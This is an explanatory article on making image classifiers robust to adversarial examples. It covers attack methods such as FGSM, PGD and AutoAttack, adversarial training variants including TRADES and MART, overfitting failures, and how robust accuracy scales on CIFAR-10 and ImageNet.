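# Training-time and inference-time methods for making neural classifiers robust to adversarial examples

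## What are adversarial examples, and how is robustness to them measured?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Such errors matter wherever someone has a reason to cause them, as in malware detection or face recognition.

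Researchers have tried two ways of defending against adversarial examples. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked inputs, which changes the weights it learns. An inference-time defence keeps the trained weights fixed and changes how the network processes an input, often by altering its intermediate activations. Most of the evidence on both comes from image classification.

### Classifiers and decision boundaries

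An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, cat, horse and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores.

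A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the output to the next layer. These intermediate outputs are called activations, and a layer's activations together form its representation of the input. The weights are normally fixed after training, but the activations change with each image.

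Each image can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie, so crossing it changes the predicted class. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example nearby whenever the boundary is close enough.

### What the attacker may do

The threat model defines what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and how close the attacked image must be to the original. The attacked image is x + δ, where x is the original image and the perturbation δ is the list of changes to its pixel values. Researchers usually limit the size of δ, as measured by a norm, to a perturbation budget ε.

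The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 means that no value can change by more than 8 of the original steps, though all 3,072 values may change at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about 2.3 steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so robustness figures under the two norms aren't directly comparable.

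The budget is meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, and it usually is. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*) estimated that about one in ten CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fitted their original labels. These norms also leave out many changes a real attacker could make, such as rotating the image or shifting its colours. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020, *RobustBench*) call resistance to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness.

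The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights. A black-box attacker does not, and must either send inputs to the network and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network both ways with the same seven-step method. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the attack used the network's own weights, and 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy. Robustness tests usually assume a white-box attacker, because a defence that works only while its weights stay secret is fragile.

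### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that changes of 3% per value could matter at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with the simplest possible classifier, one with a linear score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding δ to the input changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can maximize this change by raising each input value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. Each term then equals ε|wᵢ|, so the total change is ε × n × m, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

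A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing one value by ε shifts s by only about 0.0003. Changing all of them can shift s by 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If s is the log-odds between two classes, lowering it by 0.96 divides the odds by 2.6, which is enough to reduce a 70% confidence to 47% and change the prediction.

If random noise moves each value up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift in this example is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the worst case. This is why a model can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner. With weights of the same size, doubling the number of input values doubles the worst-case shift, even though the largest change to any one value is still ε.

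Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of digit images. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a much larger budget than those used for photographs. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that common designs behave linearly enough for the argument to apply. Their main evidence is that an attack that assumes linearity works on these networks.

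### FGSM and PGD

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image, using the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. FGSM takes one step:

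x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is exactly the worst case for the two-class linear classifier above. For a deep network, the method assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line to the edge of the budget, an assumption that often fails because the loss curves.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

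xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm this is just clipping. Take a pixel value of 100 and a budget of 8, so that the allowed range is 92 to 108. Suppose that the attack starts at a random point in that range, say 103, and moves up in steps of 2. It reaches 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again, which FGSM's single step does not permit. (The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient itself and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε.)

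The difference is large in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of a wide CIFAR-10 network, one on ordinary images and the other on PGD examples regenerated throughout training, so that the weights minimised the loss that the attack maximised. They then attacked both copies at ε = 8/255.

| Share of test images classified correctly | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
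| Trained on ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Someone who had tried only FGSM might conclude that the ordinary network resists about a third of attacks. It resists almost none.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy, shown in the "no attack" column above, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may also leave the image unaltered.

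Nobody can compute the strict figure for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and count the images that survive it. A surviving image may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed, which makes the measured number an upper bound on the true one. The 32.7% and the 3.5% in the table are both valid upper bounds for the same network, and one of them is nearly useless. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack and the budget. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove lower bounds, but these often fall well short of the real robustness.)

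PGD can also mislead. It depends on a well-chosen step size, and with cross-entropy it can stall on a very confident network, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove such problems. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, with settings that nobody has to tune:

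1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by a constant changes nothing. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
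3. FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces an error, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, so each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, which had a clean accuracy of 87.14%. Its robust accuracy was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% against the four attacks individually, and 44.04% against all four together. The combined figure is lower because the attacks succeed on slightly different images.

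AutoAttack was meant as a minimum test. A defence can still pass it because of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In that case, only an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, gives a believable estimate of its robustness.

### The common benchmarks

Besides CIFAR-10, researchers often measure robustness on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers on all three by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and adds any lower figures found with other attacks. Its budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

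The leaderboard's entry rules matter for any comparison between training-time and inference-time methods. Croce and colleagues excluded networks that have zero gradients across most inputs, use randomness in their computation, or run an optimisation loop at inference, because such defences often make standard attacks fail without improving robustness much. Adversarially trained networks generally meet these rules, but many inference-time defences do not, so the evidence on those defences comes from one-off evaluations of uneven quality.

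### Fixed in training or altered at inference

Adversarial training sets the weights of an otherwise ordinary network, which then processes every input in the same way. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, call this a static defence and contrast it with adaptive defences, which adjust the input, parameters or activations at inference. Some simpler inference-time defences apply the same fixed change to the activations for every image.

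A trained network can be split into an early part, f₁, which turns the image x into activations, and a late part, f₂, which turns activations into scores, so its ordinary output is f₂(f₁(x)). Adversarial training changes the weights of f₁ and f₂. A defence that cleans the input computes f₂(f₁(P(x))), where P is the cleaning step. A defence that modifies activations computes f₂(T(f₁(x))), where T might shrink some activations, remove others or push them towards values typical of clean images.

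The two approaches overlap. Activations depend on weights, so adversarial training changes a network's representations as well as its decision boundary. Inserting T creates a new function from images to scores, with its own decision boundary, even though the weights of f₁ and f₂ stay the same. Some inference-time defences also need training. Seven of the nine that Croce and colleagues examined relied on an additional network, in some cases trained jointly with the classifier.

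Many of these defences are also added to a network that has already been adversarially trained, which makes their reported robust accuracy easy to misread. It must be compared with that of the same trained network without the added defence, under an attack at least as strong. One of the nine defences had a robust accuracy of 61.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its underlying network reached 63.0% alone.

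## How does adversarial training move a classifier's decision boundary?

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and E the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the loss under the perturbation δ that raises it most, which the attacker tries to find, and the defender minimizes the average of that loss by adjusting the weights. If the loss is small enough for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget can succeed.

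Under the ℓ∞ norm, the allowed perturbations fill a box around each image. Ordinary training only has to put the image on the right side of the decision boundary, while adversarial training has to put the whole box there. A straight boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through many of the boxes around them, so a robust boundary often has to bend more, and the network needs enough capacity to represent it. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD adversarial examples, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training worked for the same networks.

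### One training step

Training repeats four operations:

1. Draw a batch, a small random group of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random point inside its box. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as ordinary inputs, and change the weights slightly to lower it.

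The attack on the next batch then uses the new weights. A set of adversarial examples made in advance would not be enough, because the boundary could move away from those examples and towards others. Repeating the attack makes each update take several times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Changing the weights in the fourth operation also changes which perturbation is worst, so the update might not lower the worst-case loss. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that does lower it. Real networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests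 that a single run per image is usually good enough.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The worst attack on a linear score, as described earlier, shifts it by ε|wᵢ| for each input value. Here the whole shift goes against the correct label, so the worst-case margin is

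y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Dividing the original margin by ‖w‖₁ gives the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary, so a correctly classified point withstands every attack exactly when that distance is greater than ε.

Adversarial training of this classifier replaces the margin in the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), with the worst-case margin. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But weight decay penalizes the weights however well the classifier is doing. Adversarial training subtracts the penalty from the margin, so it has almost no effect on an example whose margin is already large.

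The formula also determines which features should receive weight. Suppose a feature has the value v in the direction of the correct class, and the classifier gives it a positive weight w. The feature adds wv to the ordinary margin but only w(v − ε) to the worst-case margin. If v is between 0 and ε, the feature therefore increases the ordinary margin but reduces the worst-case margin.

Suppose an input has one strong feature of value 1 and fifty weak features of value 0.05, all pointing to the correct class. Suppose also that b is 0 and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1.

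| Weights | Score without attack | Largest loss to the attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on all 51 features | 1 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.5 | 0.1 × 51 = 5.1 | −1.6 |
| 1 on the strong feature, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first classifier has the higher score but gives the wrong answer under attack. Its boundary is 3.5/51, or about 0.07, from the input, while the second classifier's boundary is at distance 1. Adversarial training moves the boundary by shifting weight from the fifty weak features to the strong one.

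Ordinary training would gain little from the weak features in this example, because the strong one is always right. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version in which the strong feature is sometimes wrong. It is +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each mostly noise, whose average is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other. With 10,000 of them, each averaging ±0.04 with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that combines them can be right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can reverse all those averages. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, then has a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training of the same classifier yields 95% with or without the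 attack, slightly less than the ordinary version achieves on clean inputs.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) extended this picture to image datasets. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and non-robust otherwise. In the example above, the strong feature is robust because the attack only cuts it from 1 to 0.9, while the weak features are non-robust because the attack turns each from 0.05 to −0.05.

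Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many patterns that predict the class but that people can't see, and that networks become vulnerable by using them. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these patterns from visible ones, because both lower the loss. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on the invisible patterns, because the attack run during training changes them to indicate a wrong class.

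They supported this with two experiments. In the first, they used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until its activations just before the network's final layer matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. This preserved the features that the robust network used and made the others uninformative. Ordinary training on the new images, without attacks, produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

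The second experiment isolated the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. When the new classes were random, a network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. Because a tiny amount of the visible features might leak into the perturbations and raise accuracy, they also tried a stricter version in which every original class always received the same wrong label. A network relying on visible features in that version would misclassify the test images, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

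These results are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise, but they don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples, constructed by another researcher, that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also object that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and they dispute that it can. The case for adversarial training doesn't depend on who is right, because its objective penalises any perturbation that raises the loss, whether or not the perturbation exploits a useful feature.

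### How the boundary turns

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case simple enough to solve, with an ℓ2 budget and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points for each class. Suppose an input has two measurements. The class averages are +1 and −1 on the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two measurements are equally informative. The best ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. Its boundary runs almost parallel to the first axis, only 0.2 from the average point of each class, so a small change to the second measurement is enough to move an input across it.

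Adversarial training keeps the class averages but treats the measurements as noisier than they are, increasing the noise of the precise measurement by the largest proportion. Using a moderate attack strength in the formula (1/λ = 0.1, where λ falls as the attack gets stronger) changes the weights to about 0.84 and 0.73. The boundary rotates by about 43 degrees, and its distance from the class averages rises from 0.2 to 0.82.

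A deep network's decision boundary can't be plotted in 3,072 dimensions, but the network's input gradients give some idea of which way the boundary faces. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as images, they looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They also ran PGD with much larger perturbations than those used in training. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the original for ordinary networks, but often like real members of another class for adversarially trained ones. Crossing an adversarially trained network's boundary therefore tends to require a change that a person would also notice, at least in the direction PGD follows.

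### TRADES and MART

An attacked image can count as an error for two reasons. The network may misclassify the original, or it may classify the original correctly but have a boundary within ε of it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second share the boundary error, so that

robust error = natural error + boundary error

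For the PGD-trained network from Mądry's group, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, the measured errors are 12.7% and 41.5%, which add up to 54.2%. The min-max objective above treats both kinds alike. Zhang and colleagues designed a method, TRADES, whose loss has a separate term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image and rewards the correct label. The second compares the network's output on that image with its output on the attacked one. Later versions usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This second term rewards the network for giving nearly the same answer throughout the box, whether or not that answer is correct, and so pushes the boundary away from the image. The inner attack,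 PGD, now searches for the point where the output differs most from the original output. It has to start from a slightly shifted image, because at x itself the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

The constant β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how heavily training penalizes inconsistency. At β = 0 the method is ordinary training. A very large β favours a network that gives every image the same output, which is perfectly consistent but useless for classification. Zhang and colleagues tested intermediate values on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network, and a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

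A later method, MART, gives extra attention to images that the network already gets wrong without an attack. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes its loss compactly as

BCE(f(x + δ), y) + γ · (1 − p(x)) · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

where p(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of the unaltered image, and γ is usually 6. The first term is cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. The second is a consistency term like that of TRADES, but with a weight that depends on the image. An image with p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.8. Plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART are still the usual starting points for new defences: Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested their method on top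 of all three.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Replacing the inner PGD attack with one step of FGSM saves computation. This often works for a while, but then robust accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD training ended at about 50%.

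This happens because FGSM takes a single full-size step, which always lands on a corner of the box. A network can learn to classify those corners correctly by making its loss bend sharply inside the box, while the decision boundary still passes through the box. FGSM then finds no errors, and the network trains on examples that are no longer adversarial. PGD can follow the bends in the loss, so it still finds the errors. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the result to a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data that a network learns to respond to in a special way.

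Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse every 100 batches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 before the collapse to zero afterwards. Robust accuracy measured with a weak three-step version of PGD rose to 86%, a clear case of gradient masking.

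Pan also kept a running average of the weights over recent training, and this averaged network kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% in either direction but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

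The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the box. The better-supported explanation for why this helps, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and over a shorter distance the loss is closer to a straight line, as FGSM assumes. Wong and colleagues thought it helped by making the attacks more varied. The benefit shrinks as the budget grows. At a budget of 16/255, training with a random start gave 22.2% robust accuracy, against 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. A random start can also delay the collapse without preventing it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia and colleagues (2022) saw the collapse move from about the 20th epoch (pass through the training set) to the 70th.

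Other remedies act on the curvature directly. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalizes differences in direction between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Pan tests the network with PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops sharply. In Pan's CIFAR-10 experiments, the underlying one-step method collapsed in half the runs without the reset and in none with it. But that method already included terms that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close together. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

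### Robust overfitting

Training with multi-step PGD mostly avoids this collapse, but the classifier gradually overfits. In ordinary deep learning, longer training seldom does much harm to test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. The attack still works properly during this overfitting, but the boundary fits the boxes around the training images ever more closely, in a way that generalizes less and less to new images.

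The standard remedy is early stopping: testing the network on held-out attacked images during training and keeping the best version. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, this reduced robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping could match newer methods that had seemed better, so part of the apparent progress came from when people stopped training. Averaging the weights over training also helps. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes both remedies as partial and names sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust training examples as the main suspected causes.

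More data comes closer to removing the problem. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Without extra data, the best version of the model appeared around epoch 86. With 20 million extra images generated by a diffusion model, the best version came at the end of training, and early stopping made little difference.

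Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at what changes inside the network during this decline. Some features belong to a single class, and others are common to several, as wheels are to automobiles and trucks. To measure the shared ones, they recorded how much each activation before the final layer contributed to the score of the correct class, averaged this over the attacked test images of each class, and added up the similarities between classes. For a network trained at 8/255, the total and the robust accuracy rose and fell together:

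| Point in training | Use of shared features | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best version | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that when an image shows an automobile, features shared with other classes, such as wheels, help the network rule out cats and birds but also raise the score for "truck". Early in training, when the loss is high, the benefit outweighs the harm. Later, the network can reduce its remaining training loss by relying on features that only automobiles have, such as the shape of the roof, but then it has less evidence to use when an attack disturbs those features. In a simplified linear model with three classes, they proved that adversarial training above a certain perturbation budget gives the shared features no weight, even though giving them some weight would make the model more likely to classify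 attacked images correctly.

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, under an ℓ2 budget and in a vision transformer. After catastrophic overfitting, the measure of shared features fell to 2.1. The network also memorises training images at the same time, so these correlations don't establish how much of the decline comes from the lost features. Training with soft labels provides some further support. Soft labels assign some probability to other classes, so an automobile image might count as slightly truck-like, and the network is penalised less for using wheels. When Wei and colleagues took soft labels from a second, trained network, the use of shared features barely changed between the best version and the last, and robust overfitting was much milder.

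## How much robustness has adversarial training achieved, and what limits it?

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack has risen from 44% to about 75%. An ordinarily trained network scores 0% on the same test. More and better training images account for more of the rise than better training methods do, and larger networks also helped. In the most detailed extrapolation of this trend, accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take an infeasible amount of compute.

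### From 44% to 75%

Many groups have trained the same networks, so we can partly separate these causes. A common choice is WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is 10 times as wide as a basic version. RobustBench lists the version from Mądry's group at 44.04%. TRADES reached 53.08% with the same design, though at its slightly smaller budget of 0.031. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), whose method perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, reached 56.17%. The best listed version without extra data, from 2022, reached 58.04%. Better methods therefore added about 14 points on this network, most of them by 2020.

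Extra data then took over as the main source of progress. To reduce overfitting, researchers first added real images from elsewhere, then images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Five versions of a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, show what this achieved:

| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.20% |
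| 1 million generated | 2021 | 64.25% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 65.88% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 66.11% |
| 50 million from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 70.69% |

The training recipes also changed somewhat from row to row, so not every point of improvement can be attributed to the data. Still, the last two rows suggest that the quality of generated images matters a great deal, since half as many images gave 4.6 points more.

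Network size has a smaller effect on robustness. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images to train three networks of increasing size. Robust accuracy was 58.6% for a ResNet-18, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for the WideResNet-70-16 in the table.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. They concluded that the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. With the same training computation, they trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and got 71.59%. They then trained a WideResNet-94-16, with 366 million weights, on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71%, three points above the previous record. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training on generated images alone.

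The 73.71% network is still at the top of RobustBench's list. (MeanSparse, an operation added to the same network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cuts that to 73.10%.)

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached slightly higher robust accuracy with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and lets the representation of each patch draw on all the others. Earlier vision transformers had been less robust than WideResNets on CIFAR-10, apparently because transformers need more data. A large one, ViT-L/2, trained with TRADES on 50 million generated images mixed with real ones, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10. A similar network reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100, where the best entry on RobustBench has 42.67%.

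Much of this came from training longer. After 2,000 epochs, the smaller ViT-B/2 had 71.31%, barely ahead of the WideResNet's 70.69%. ViT-L/2 had 72.17% at that stage and gained the remaining 2.8 points by 10,000 epochs. At the usual 50,000 images per epoch, 10,000 epochs is 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson's record network was trained on. ViT-L/2 beats that network by about 1.3 points. The paper reports a lead of 3.9 points because it compares against an older record.

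Wu and colleagues also provide the cleanest measurement of how much generated data improves robustness. They trained ViT-B/2 repeatedly with the same settings, varying only the proportion of generated images. Its robust accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.9% with no generated images and 73.8% with 90% generated images.

RobustBench doesn't list these transformers, so the 74.97% comes from the group's own run of AutoAttack. There is little reason to distrust it, because the network has no randomness or inference-time optimisation that could interfere with the attack. It still seems to be the highest figure for adversarial training alone. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63%, but its network uses randomness instead of adversarial training and was tested with a version of AutoAttack meant for such networks.

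### ImageNet

On ImageNet the budget is only 4/255, but an attacker has far more pixels to change and classes to confuse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four well-known robust networks on one set of 1,000 images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ResNet-101 classified 42.2% correctly, a ViT-B/16 49.7%, a ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and a Swin-L 62.3%. Another 17 networks from RobustBench ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. With only 1,000 images, the sampling error is about ±3 points, so the ranking of the best few networks is unreliable.

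The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet is 71.0%, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a transformer with a billion weights on a dataset of a billion images, first at low resolution to save compute and then more intensively. The ImageNet record also came from scale, although most groups haven't tried this. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), 29 of 30 robust ImageNet networks use no additional training data.

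### How far can scaling go?

To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. The images came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on the test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is the loss that would remain if N and D grew without limit. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

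B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance, FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and equals 0 when they match. The best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54. The fitted relations are

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Poorer images therefore raise the floor, E′. They also lower B′, which means that there is less to gain from adding more of them.

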